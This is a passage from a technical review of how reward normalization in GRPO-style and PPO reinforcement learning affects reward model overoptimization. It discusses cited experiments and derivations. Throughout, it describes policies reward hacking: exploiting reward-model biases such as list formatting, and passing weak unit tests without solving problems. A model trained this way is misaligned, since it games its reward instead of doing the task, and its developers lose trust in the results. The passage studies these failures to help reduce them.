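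Ranking also limits how far the optimum can move from the reference model. By that formula, training can multiply a response's probability by at most $e^{1/\beta}/Z$, or about $1/\beta$. At $\beta = 0.05$ this is 20, far below the general limit of 485 million for rewards between 0 and 1. The optimum's divergence from the reference model is about $\log(1/\beta) - 1$, or 2 nats at the same $\beta$, compared with 200 nats for normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1. An exploit can still spread if the reference model already uses it. If the exploit accounts for the top-scoring 1% of the reference model's responses, the optimum raises its share to 18%.

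*GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) ranks the current policy's responses within each GRPO group. The best response gets an advantage of +2, the worst gets −2, and the rest get evenly spaced values in between. Scores of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 12 therefore become advantages of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The response that scored 3 gets a positive advantage, whereas group normalization would give it a negative one.

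However, the best response always receives +2, even if the whole group is excellent and the differences are noise, so the pressure never saturates. Choi and colleagues prove that the mean square of the gradient noise is larger than in GRPO, by a factor of 1.7 with their groups of eight, and they link this to a faster rise in KL divergence. Their policies reached higher proxy rewards than GRPO's and won most comparisons by a language-model judge at equal numbers of training steps. Those comparisons were not made at equal KL divergence, so they don't show whether ranking makes better use of the reward model or only moves the policy faster.

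## The algebra of dividing by a group's standard deviation

Group normalization subtracts the group's mean $\bar r$ from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$. The code adds a small constant $\epsilon$, often $10^{-6}$, to $\sigma$ to prevent division by zero.

Few people object to subtracting the group's mean score. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that this gives RLOO's advantages multiplied by $(G-1)/G$, where $G$ is the group size. With the scores 0, 1, 2, 3 and 12, the top response gets an advantage of 8.4 instead of RLOO's 10.5. Multiplying the learning rate by $G/(G-1)$ makes up the difference. No single learning rate can make up for dividing by the standard deviation, because the standard deviation differs from prompt to prompt.

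### The same advantages from different scores

Suppose the policy writes four responses to each of two prompts.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 3.00, 3.01, 3.02, 3.03 |
| Standard deviation | 1.118 | 0.01118 |
| Advantages | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model predicts that people would prefer the best response to the worst 95% of the time on prompt A and 50.7% of the time on prompt B. The advantages are identical on both prompts because multiplying all the differences by a constant multiplies both the numerator and the divisor by that constant. The mean square of a group's advantages is always 1, unless the scores are so close that $\epsilon$ matters.

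GRPO divides the reward by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$ but doesn't divide the KL penalty, so each prompt has its own effective KL coefficient, $\beta\sigma$. Relative to the KL penalty, a point of reward counts 100 times as much on prompt B as on prompt A. No single change to $\beta$ can reproduce this, though one could reproduce the effect of dividing every reward by the same fixed number.

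The division can also change the direction of the update on a single prompt. *GradAlign* (2026) proves this for a policy that chooses among three equally likely responses and draws two at a time. In groups of two, GRPO gives the better response +1 and the worse one −1, however much their rewards differ. Suppose the three responses are worth 0, 1 and 10. The average is 3.67, so an ordinary policy gradient makes the response worth 1 less likely. With the division, that response gets +1 when paired with the 0 and −1 when paired with the 10. These pairings are equally likely, so on average its probability stays the same.

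### Right-or-wrong rewards and the difficulty bias

In mathematics and programming, the reward often comes from a program that returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a share $p$ of the group is correct, the mean is $p$ and the variance is

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

The standard deviation is therefore $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. A correct answer gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, and a wrong answer gets $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. The table compares two groups of eight answers.

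| | 4 right, 4 wrong | 7 right, 1 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Advantages without division | 0.50 and −0.50 | 0.125 and −0.875 |
| Advantages with division | 1.00 and −1.00 | 0.38 and −2.65 |
| Relative size of update without division | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Relative size of update with division | 0.50 | 0.33 |

The last two rows use a result from Bay and Yearick. The update on a prompt points in the direction of the average log-probability gradient of the right answers minus that of the wrong answers. Its length is proportional to $\sigma$ with the division and to $\sigma^2$ without it.

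*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) calls this reweighting a *question-level difficulty bias*, because the division gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the policy. The paper's variant, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. It also drops GRPO's division of the loss by response length, which makes the penalty per token smaller for longer wrong answers. Comparing GRPO with Dr. GRPO tests both changes at once.

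Dividing by the standard deviation doubles the update from the 4–4 group and triples the update from the 7–1 group, so it raises the 7–1 group's relative weight by half. The 7–1 group still moves the policy less than the 4–4 group does, although its single wrong answer gets the largest advantage. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's guide, therefore overstates the bias when it describes the almost unanimous groups as the ones that GRPO emphasizes most. With binary rewards and groups of eight, the relative weight can't rise by more than half, because a group with both right and wrong answers never has a standard deviation below 0.33. In groups of 64, it can rise by a factor of 4.

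In the limit of large groups, dividing by the standard deviation makes GRPO maximize $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of the success rate $p$. The slope of this function is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so an extra percentage point of success raises the objective 2.3 times as much on a prompt with a 5% or 95% success rate as on one with 50%. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) also finds that GRPO maximizes an increasing function of the success rate. A policy that answers everything correctly is best under both objectives, and the choice between them matters only when improving on one prompt means getting worse on another.

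Small groups introduce another bias. If the policy solves a prompt 5% of the time, two thirds of its groups of eight answers contain no correct one and have no effect. In the rest, about 15% are correct on average. The group mean therefore overstates the success rate, and correct answers get too little credit. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that dividing by the standard deviation rescales this bias but does not eliminate it.

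### Reward model error at full size

Binary rewards keep the divisor from becoming very small, but a reward model's scores can be arbitrarily close together. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, write the score of each response as

$$r_i = f_i + e_i$$

where $f_i$ is its true quality and $e_i$ is an error with variance $\tau^2$. The group's variance is then about $\text{Var}(f) + \tau^2$. The table shows what happens when the error has a standard deviation of 0.5.

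| | Quality varies a lot | Quality is nearly equal |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of true quality | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Divisor | 2.06 | 0.51 |
| Part of the advantage due to quality | 0.97 | 0.20 |
| Part of the advantage due to error | 0.24 | 0.98 |

The last two rows are standard deviations. Dividing by $\sigma$ changes how much each group counts, but not the ratio of quality to error within a group. Without the division, the advantages in the first group would be four times as large as those in the second. The division makes them equally large, even though error accounts for 96% of the variance in the second group.

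A reward model's errors follow patterns, such as overrating answers formatted as lists, so they cancel less over many samples than random errors would. When several responses are about equally good, a slight preference for lists can account for most of the differences in score, and dividing by the standard deviation scales these differences up to full-size advantages. Without the division, the pressure to exploit this preference would stay small. The problem could grow during training if the policy's responses become more alike in quality while the reward model still scores their formatting differently.

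*RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) reports a related pattern in agents trained on multi-step tasks. The researchers sorted prompts into six equal groups by reward variance. The reward's contribution to the gradient was smallest for the prompts with the least variance, but it remained substantial even when the variance was near zero and the rewards carried almost no useful information. To address this, they leave low-variance prompts out of each update.

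They also prove that the signal-to-noise ratio of the gradient on a prompt is at most $\sqrt{G}\,\sigma/\tau$. Since $\sigma$ includes the error, this limit never falls below $\sqrt{G}$. The proof also works with the standard deviation of true quality in place of $\sigma$, which gives a more informative limit. For groups of eight, this second limit is 11.3 in the first column of the table and 0.57 in the second.

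Li and colleagues conclude that dividing by the group's standard deviation helps when rewards are reliable and hurts when they are noisy and close together. Their models trained on reward model scores did better without the division.

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026) prove in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that noise makes the expected advantages smaller when rewards are binary. Suppose the policy solves a prompt 5% of the time and the checker wrongly reverses 10% of its verdicts. The observed success rate rises to 14% and the standard deviation rises from 0.22 to 0.35, and the expected normalized advantage of a truly correct answer over a wrong one falls by half. This result is compatible with the previous one, despite appearing to be its opposite, because noise inflates the divisor, which shrinks the part of the advantage due to quality, and error makes up the rest.

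### Why a smaller bonus may not help

Developers often add a reward for something other than completing the task, such as correct formatting, and multiply it by a small weight $\lambda$ so that it can't outweigh the main reward. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) shows that this safeguard can fail under group normalization.

If every response in a group fails, they all get the same task reward $C$. With a bonus score $s_i$ for each response, the rewards are $R_i = C + \lambda s_i$, and ignoring $\epsilon$ the advantages are

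$$\hat A_i = \frac{\lambda(s_i - \bar s)}{\lambda\sigma_s} = \frac{s_i - \bar s}{\sigma_s}$$

where $\sigma_s$ is the standard deviation of the bonus scores. The weight $\lambda$ cancels.

Suppose success earns 10 points, the bonus weight $\lambda$ is 0.1, and four attempts have bonus scores of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. If all four fail, as is likely when the policy can't yet do the task, the bonus alone determines their advantages, which are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Reducing $\lambda$ to 0.001 leaves these essentially unchanged. If the first attempt succeeds, its advantage is 1.73 and the other three get −0.585, −0.577 and −0.570, so the bonus makes a difference of only 0.015 between the highest and lowest failed attempts.

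The cancellation requires the bonus to account for nearly all of the group's spread. Wang states the condition as $\lambda\sigma_s \gg \max(\sigma_p, \epsilon)$, where $\sigma_p$ is the spread of any other reward term, here a penalty for invalid actions. If the penalty's spread is much larger, the advantages depend only on the penalty, and $\lambda$ again has no effect. Changing $\lambda$ matters when the two spreads are similar, or when differences in the bonus are so small that $\epsilon$ matters in the denominator, which for $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$ means around a millionth of a point.

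In Wang's experiments, the bonus rewarded agents for predicting what they would observe next. At each step, the agent received the change in its prediction score, multiplied by $\lambda$. These changes add up to at most $\lambda$ over an episode, but dividing by the group's standard deviation rescales the differences within a group, however small the total is. The agents learned to make accurate predictions but stopped completing tasks. Without the division, the advantages from the bonus would be $\lambda(s_i - \bar s)$, and reducing $\lambda$ would weaken them as intended.

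### The largest possible advantage

The division also limits how large an advantage can be. Let $d_i = r_i - \bar r$ be the deviations from the mean in a group of $K$ responses. They add up to zero, so the other $K-1$ deviations must add up to $-d_i$. The sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal, so

$$\sum_{j=1}^{K} d_j^2 \;\ge\; d_i^2 + \frac{d_i^2}{K-1} = \frac{K}{K-1}\,d_i^2$$

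If the code divides the sum of squares by $K$ to get the variance, no advantage can exceed $\sqrt{K-1}$ in size. If it divides by $K-1$, the limit is $(K-1)/\sqrt{K}$. For a group of eight, these limits are 2.65 and 2.47. The one wrong answer in the 7–1 group has an advantage of −2.65, which is at the first limit.

Dividing by the standard deviation caps the advantage that an exploit can get from an extreme score. If the top score among 0, 1, 2, 3 and 12 were 1,000 instead, its advantage would rise only from 1.95 to 2.00, whereas subtracting the mean alone would give about 800. But the four other responses would then all get about −0.5, so the update would hardly distinguish the best of them from the worst.

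The limit depends on what the code counts as a member of the group. In Wang's program, every step of every attempt was a separate member, so four attempts of 50 steps formed a group of 200 with a limit of about 14. The largest advantages he measured were between 5 and 9, far above the limit of 1.5 for a group of four.

The same limit applies to penalties for cheating. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies policies that learn to pass a weak check, such as a few unit tests, without solving the problem. A stronger check can catch these hacks but is too resource-intensive to run on every response. A standard approach is to check a random sample and increase the penalty to make up for the hacks that are missed. With 28% of passing responses checked, a hack that would normally receive −0.8 receives −5.94 when caught.

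Group normalization removes most of that increase. The caught response can't have an advantage below $-(K-1)/\sqrt K$, and as the penalty grows, every other response approaches $+1/\sqrt K$, including the hacks that escaped. The paper calculates the total advantage of all hacks, divided by the group size, for a group with four hacks and four honest failures. It is +0.468 without checks and −0.468 if the strong check covers every passing response. With random checks and the larger penalty, it is +0.016, so on average the update still slightly favors hacking. In training, random checks with the larger penalty kept hacking below 1% without the division, but in a single run with the division, 19% of late responses were hacks.

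A rare hack also gets more reinforcement per response than a common one. In a group of 16, a successful hack has an advantage of 3.75 if all the other responses fail, but only 0.97 if eight responses use the hack and the rest fail. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* therefore recommends reserving strong checks, when they are limited, for the groups with the fewest passing responses.

### The case for dividing

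One reason to divide by the group's standard deviation is to reduce noise in the gradient. Without the division, prompts whose rewards vary widely can dominate a batch. El Mansouri and colleagues note that dividing shrinks the advantages on these prompts and enlarges them on prompts with more consistent rewards, which makes training more stable.

*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) defends the division in more detail. A gradient gives the slope only at the current point. The rate at which the slope changes nearby is the *curvature*, and the higher it is, the smaller a safe step is. For binary rewards, the paper proves that the curvature of a prompt's success rate $p$ is at most a constant times $p(1-p)$ at the current point. A step can reach places where the curvature is higher, but throughout the region that a GRPO step can reach, it is at most a constant times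 $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, the standard deviation that GRPO divides by. Dividing by it therefore makes steps larger on prompts where larger steps are safe.

Their convergence guarantee for GRPO is better than for the same method without division if the average standard deviation within prompts is below 0.4. In a run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the average fell to about 0.19. This compares two upper bounds, and the proof makes strong assumptions: exact gradients, a simplified policy, one correct answer per question, and no interference between updates on different prompts. The researchers measured this interference and found little at the start of training but more later.

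They also suggest choosing prompts in proportion to their standard deviations, then dividing by the standard deviation as usual. The two factors cancel on average, so the expected update points in the direction that raises the average success rate, without the difficulty bias. This version has a convergence guarantee even when prompts interfere.

Dividing by each prompt's standard deviation raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's training accuracy on grade-school mathematics by about 3 points on easy problems and 7 on hard ones after 300 steps, compared with no division. The difference disappeared with the 7-billion-parameter model when it could already solve most of the training problems.

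These results are good evidence that the division can speed up learning from a reliable checker. But the theory is about how efficiently training raises the reward, whether that reward reflects true quality or the errors of a flawed reward model. Wang adds that the defence fails when a small bonus accounts for most of the variation within a group.

### Dividing by the whole batch's standard deviation

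Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE++*, keep the division but compute the standard deviation over the whole batch. One version of their method samples a single response per prompt, subtracts the KL penalty from its reward, and normalizes with the batch's mean and standard deviation. The other samples several per prompt, subtracts each group's mean, and then normalizes over the batch. The table applies the second version to a batch containing only prompts A and B.

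| Divisor | Best response to A | Best response to B |
|---|---|---|
| Group's standard deviation (GRPO) | 1.34 | 1.34 |
| None (Dr. GRPO) | 1.50 | 0.015 |
| Batch's standard deviation (REINFORCE++) | 1.90 | 0.019 |

Sharing one divisor preserves the 100-fold difference between the prompts, so it avoids the difficulty bias and most of the noise amplification. It also stops a bonus weight from canceling in a failed group, unless every group in the batch fails. The single-response version leaves the reward model's per-prompt offsets in place.

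Hu and colleagues make three arguments against dividing by the group's standard deviation. One is a proof that it gives a biased estimate of the advantage, although by their definition even dividing by a fixed number would be biased. The important part of the proof is that a response with an unusual reward increases the standard deviation its own reward is divided by. In a group of eight with normally distributed rewards, a response three standard deviations from the true mean raises the typical divisor from about 0.9 to 1.3, but in a batch of 1,024 the effect is negligible.

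They also say that advantages explode when a group's rewards are nearly equal, but no advantage can exceed $\sqrt{K-1}$ in magnitude. The actual problem is that tiny differences in reward produce advantages of ordinary size. Their third argument is that GRPO rewards a response for beating other responses to the same prompt instead of for being good in general. This results from subtracting the group's mean, which their own second version also does.

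Batch normalization removes most of the protection against extreme scores. An advantage can reach about 32 in a batch of 1,024 responses, compared with at most 2.65 in a GRPO group of eight. Suppose one exploit scores 10 points above its own group's mean, and the other responses in the batch have a standard deviation of 1 once their group means are subtracted. The exploit then gets an advantage of about 9.5.

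Hu and colleagues compared GRPO with the single-response version of REINFORCE++ on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using a learned reward model. GRPO's reward and KL divergence both rose quickly, which they interpret as a sign of reward hacking. But the two trained models scored almost the same on a chat benchmark, 46.8 for GRPO and 46.7 for REINFORCE++. The methods also differed in the number of responses per prompt and the placement of the KL penalty, so the faster divergence can't be attributed to the divisor alone.

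## Overoptimization measured against a gold reward model

When reward and KL divergence both rise quickly, the policy may be improving quickly or exploiting the reward model. Telling these apart requires measuring true quality at many points during training, which would be expensive with human judges. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of the judges, and many later experiments on overoptimization copy their design.

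### A reward model in place of people

The gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. Gao and colleagues used it to label 100,000 comparisons between two responses to a prompt, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these comparisons. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 policy against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n sampling, and tracked the proxy and gold scores as the policy moved away from its starting point. They did not use the gold score directly in training the policy.

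One test prompt is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 samples, a 12-million-parameter proxy gave its highest score, 0.23, to "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 samples, the top-scoring answer was about tornadoes full of sharp debris, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. The gold score changes erratically on single prompts like this one, and a regular pattern appears only in averages over many prompts.

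A gold reward model can't be used to detect flaws in the human preferences it was trained on. If labelers prefer responses that only look good, as they did when they favored copied sentences in OpenAI's 2019 summaries, the gold model will favor those responses too. Gao and colleagues also warn that their results might not carry over to human judges, because reward models resemble one another.

### Two curves for gold reward

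The study measures distance from the initial policy as $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. Two formulas describe how the average gold reward $R$ changes with distance, one for best-of-n and one for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

$R$ is zero for the initial policy and is measured in standard deviations of the gold scores. The constant $\alpha$ describes the early gains, and $\beta$ describes how strongly those gains erode. This $\beta$ is fitted to the results and is not the KL coefficient, which is also written $\beta$.

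Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trial and error. They chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right near the start of optimization, where its slope is infinite.

The second curve peaks where its slope is zero, at $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$, and the gold reward there is $\beta d$. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.2$, values chosen only for illustration, the peak is at $d = e^2 \approx 7.4$, a KL divergence of about 55 nats, and the gold reward is 1.48. The table extends this curve and compares it with one that has a smaller $\beta$.

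| KL divergence (nats) | 10 | 55 | 150 | 403 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold reward, $\alpha = 0.6$, $\beta = 0.2$ | 1.17 | 1.48 | 1.21 | 0.00 |
| Gold reward, $\alpha = 0.6$, $\beta = 0.15$ | 1.35 | 2.22 | 2.75 | 3.01 |

At 403 nats, a policy on the first curve is no better than before training, while a policy on the second is at its peak. Cutting $\beta$ by a quarter thus doubles the best achievable gold reward. For best-of-n, gold reward peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where it reaches $\alpha^2/4\beta$.

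The second curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) fitted it to three such methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold reward. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the evidence for the rise and fall is stronger than the evidence for the logarithmic form.

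### What raises the peak

Larger proxy reward models were overoptimized less. For reinforcement learning, the same $\alpha$ fitted proxies of every size, while $\beta$ fell as the proxy grew, as the two rows of the table show. More training data also helped once there were more than about 2,000 comparisons; with fewer, the proxies did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same ones did not.

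Using a larger policy had surprisingly little effect on overoptimization. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than the 1.2-billion-parameter policy and gained less from training, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same.

Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that two proxies with the same validation loss (their error on held-out comparisons) are equally robust, even if their size and training data differ. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reproduced the main trends with open models but found a counterexample. Of five proxies that differed only in random seed, the one with the highest validation loss did not overoptimize under best-of-n, while others with lower losses did.

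Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same change in gold reward, both while gold reward was rising and after it began to fall. The relationship between proxy reward and gold reward was more similar across the two methods. KL divergence is therefore a poor measure for comparing the amount of optimization between methods, though it works reasonably well within one method. This is a problem for any study that changes the algorithm and the reward processing together.

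### The KL penalty as early stopping

Most of these runs had no KL penalty, and Adam largely cancels the scale of the scores, so the scale should have had little effect on training. A difference in scale alone therefore probably does not explain why large proxies did better.

In a separate set of runs, Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty while keeping the policy and the proxy at 1.2 billion parameters each. With a heavier penalty, the policy settled at a smaller KL divergence. At any given divergence, a heavier penalty raised the proxy reward but did not change the gold reward. The penalty therefore acted like early stopping, determining only how far along the gold reward curve a run went. The researchers caution that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters.

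"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" does not test reward normalization, but we can infer something about it from the paper's KL penalty result. Dividing every score by the same fixed number before adding the KL penalty only changes the effective KL coefficient. If the coefficient only affects where a run ends on a fixed curve of gold reward against KL divergence, then normalization does the same and can't raise the peak gold reward.

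Whether normalization appears to help then depends on where the run would have ended without it. On the first curve in the table, suppose that training on raw scores would end at 150 nats and that training with normalization ends at 55. Gold reward is 1.48 instead of 1.21, and normalization appears to prevent reward hacking. If training on raw scores would end at 55 nats and training with normalization ends at 10, gold reward is 1.17 instead of 1.48.

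This inference does not apply to clipping and sigmoids, which change the relative rewards of different responses, or to group normalization, which gives each prompt its own effective coefficient. Running normalization changes the coefficient during training, so the inference applies to it only if gold reward depends on how far the policy has moved and not on the path it took.

Stopping at the right point is also difficult. Coste and colleagues mislabeled 25% of their comparisons to simulate disagreement between human judges. With a single proxy, eliminating overoptimization required a KL coefficient of 0.2, which significantly lowered the final gold reward, presumably because such a strong penalty stopped the policy short of the peak. Using the lowest score from five proxies as the reward prevented overoptimization with a coefficient of only 0.01 and no notable loss. Unlike a heavier penalty,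 taking the lowest score changes which responses get the highest reward.

### Regressional Goodhart

Part of the gap between proxy and gold reward would exist even if the reward model's errors were pure noise. Suppose the proxy score is $\hat X = X + Z$, where $X$ is the gold reward and $Z$ is an independent error. A response with a very high proxy score probably has both a high gold reward and a lucky error, so its gold reward is on average less impressive than its score. This effect is called *regressional Goodhart*. If both quantities are normally distributed, the expected gold reward of a response with proxy score $\hat x$ is

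$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat X = \hat x] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(\hat x - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the gold reward has a standard deviation of 1 and the error has a standard deviation of 0.5, the fraction is $1/1.25 = 0.8$. A response that scores 5 points above average is then expected to be 4 points better than average, with the other point due to error.

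Rescaling can't improve this ratio. Dividing the proxy score by 2 halves the contributions of $X$ and $Z$ alike, so the same response still scores highest. Clipping would hurt here, because a higher score means a better response on average, even among the highest scores.

Such noise makes gold reward rise more slowly than proxy reward, but it can't make gold reward fall. Since gold reward did fall, Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise breaks the formula's assumptions, as heavy-tailed errors would, or something else also contributed. They mainly suspect *extremal Goodhart*, in which the policy produces responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy may have learned that longer answers are better because this was true of every answer in its training data. They attribute the shortfall in $\alpha$ to regressional Goodhart and most of $\beta$ to extremal Goodhart.

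The distinction matters for clipping because a ceiling on the reward can help only where higher proxy scores no longer indicate better responses, and where that happens depends on the proxy and its training data. Retraining the proxy on fresh comparisons addresses this problem directly. By the paper's formula, splitting the distance $d$ into $k$ rounds with a new proxy each time would add $\beta_{\text{RL}}\, d \log k$ to the final gold reward, if the constants stayed the same from round to round. Retraining would not reduce regressional Goodhart.

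### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simple model in which each possible response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the gain in gold reward is at most

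$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the initial policy can't raise the limit. Even with $p = 1$, the most generous case, the logarithm is 7.1 for 600 comparisons and 13.3 for 300,000. Five hundred times as much data therefore raises the limit on the gain by only 37%.

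The proof covers every way of using the comparisons, so within this model no normalization or clipping of the proxy could do better than the limit allows. But the model makes the strong assumption that rewards are independent across responses. A comparison therefore gives no information about other responses, whereas a real reward model generalizes from the responses it was trained on to new ones.

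The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. Aouad and colleagues took 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each and optimized against each proxy using two methods, best-of-n and reweighting the responses in proportion to $e^{r/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the KL coefficient. They recorded the highest gold reward across many strengths of optimization. Dividing a proxy's scores by a constant would hardly have changed this peak, because it doesn't affect best-of-n and is equivalent to changing $\beta$ in the reweighting.

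For the smallest proxy under best-of-n, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, $\log M$ 99.0% and $\sqrt M$ 80.3%. Slow, logarithmic growth clearly fits best, but the first two fits are too close to show whether the square root is needed for this proxy. With noiseless labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit significantly better than $\log M$ for the two larger proxies. Neither optimization method trains a policy, so PPO or GRPO could fall short of these peaks.

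### Does the spread of scores matter?

A search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment with this design that varies normalization or clipping itself. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues used a similar design in their log-sigmoid experiments, but the larger reward model they used as a judge had not labeled the proxies' training data.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) comes closest to testing the effect of reward scale. It compares five ordinary proxy reward models with an artificial one that ranks every pair of responses as the gold model does but gives them much closer scores. The ordinary proxies ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own responses correctly. Their scores for responses to the same prompt had an average variance between 0.31 and 0.63, compared with 0.11 for the artificial one.

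After six epochs of training with RLOO, which does not divide by the standard deviation, the perfect ranker produced a smaller gain in gold reward than less accurate proxies did. In the first couple of epochs, one ordinary proxy raised gold reward faster than training on the gold score did. The paper proves a lower bound on the time needed for a given gain. This bound is proportional to the variance to the power $-1/3$, so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles it.

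The reward models in this experiment were on a common scale, but their variances within prompts still differed almost sixfold. Dividing each model's scores by a single number therefore doesn't guarantee equal optimization pressure. Dividing by each group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, should remove much of the perfect ranker's disadvantage, although the paper reports that its conclusions also hold for GRPO. The proof assumes plain gradient ascent, and an optimizer such as Adam would cancel part of the slowdown if the scores shrank uniformly.

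In these short runs, faster learning mostly meant that gold reward rose faster. In a longer run, faster learning could make the policy pass the peak in gold reward sooner. The paper notes that accurate reward models are usually harder to hack.

### Advantages with uncertain signs

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) used gold reward models to evaluate their own method, SignCert-PO, and Dr. GRPO, the GRPO variant that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. They focus on the sign of the advantage because training can reinforce a bad response if the proxy reward model gets the sign wrong.

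Their method estimates how easily each sign could flip. A reward model typically computes its score as $w^\top h + b$, where $h$ is a list of numbers describing the response and $w$ contains the weights of the last layer. A response's advantage $A_j$ is then $w^\top(h_j - \bar h)$, where $\bar h$ is the group's average. The smallest change to $w$ that brings the advantage to zero has size

$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar h\rVert}$$

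SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by $1 - \epsilon/\Delta_j$, where $\epsilon$ is a percentile of the $\Delta_j$ in the batch, such as the 40th. Responses with a large $\Delta_j$, whose advantage signs are robust, keep most of their advantage. With $\epsilon$ at the 40th percentile, the 40% of responses with the most fragile signs get a negative multiplier, which reverses their updates.

The table gives the percentage of responses that the gold model ranked above a reference response. The gold model was an 8-billion-parameter reward model for the smaller policies and GPT-4.1 Nano for the larger ones.

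| Task and policy | Before RL | Dr. GRPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 91.2 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 48.6 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 50.8 |

Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by the standard deviation, left both policies worse on the instruction-following task than they were before reinforcement learning. Omitting that division is therefore not enough to prevent overoptimization.

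Perfect early stopping would have closed most of the largest gap in the table, which is for Pythia 1B. Dr. GRPO peaked at 55.8% and then fell to 21.0%, while SignCert-PO peaked at 62.1% and ended at 60.0%. SignCert-PO still needed a KL penalty, since gold reward collapsed under both methods when the KL coefficient was only 0.001. Training the proxy on five times as many comparisons helped about as much as switching to SignCert-PO, with Dr. GRPO reaching 63% in a single run.

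Ono and colleagues chose every method's settings by the gold model's win rate on the evaluation prompts, which a developer without a gold model could not do. The ranking still held when the judge was Gemma 3, which is unrelated to the other models. With that judge, 43.7% of SignCert-PO's summaries and 13.3% of Dr. GRPO's beat the reference summaries.

One of their ablations comes close to a test of a reward transformation. It ignores $h$ and weights each response by the size of its advantage alone, which works out to

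$$\tilde A_j = A_j - c \cdot \text{sign}(A_j)$$

for some constant $c$. With $c = 0.5$, advantages of 2, 0.3, −0.3 and −2 become 1.5, −0.2, 0.2 and −1.5. Clipping shrinks only the largest values, whereas this formula takes the same amount off every advantage and reverses the smallest. It reached 54.3% on summaries with Pythia 1B, so it accounts for most of SignCert-PO's improvement over Dr. GRPO.

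In this setting, much of the damage apparently came from small, unreliable differences in proxy scores, and less from a few extreme scores. Group normalization divides by the standard deviation of a group's scores, which enlarges small differences when the scores are close together, so it might have made the damage worse. Ono and colleagues did not run GRPO with this division, so they did not test this.

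## Experiments comparing reward transformations under PPO

Several studies have changed how PPO processes rewards while keeping the reward model and most other settings the same. They measure quality with language-model judges, separately trained reward models or human raters, rather than a gold model that labeled the proxy's training data. In the widest comparison, "Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF", Fu and colleagues trained the same small model on six versions of one reward.

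### Six versions of one reward

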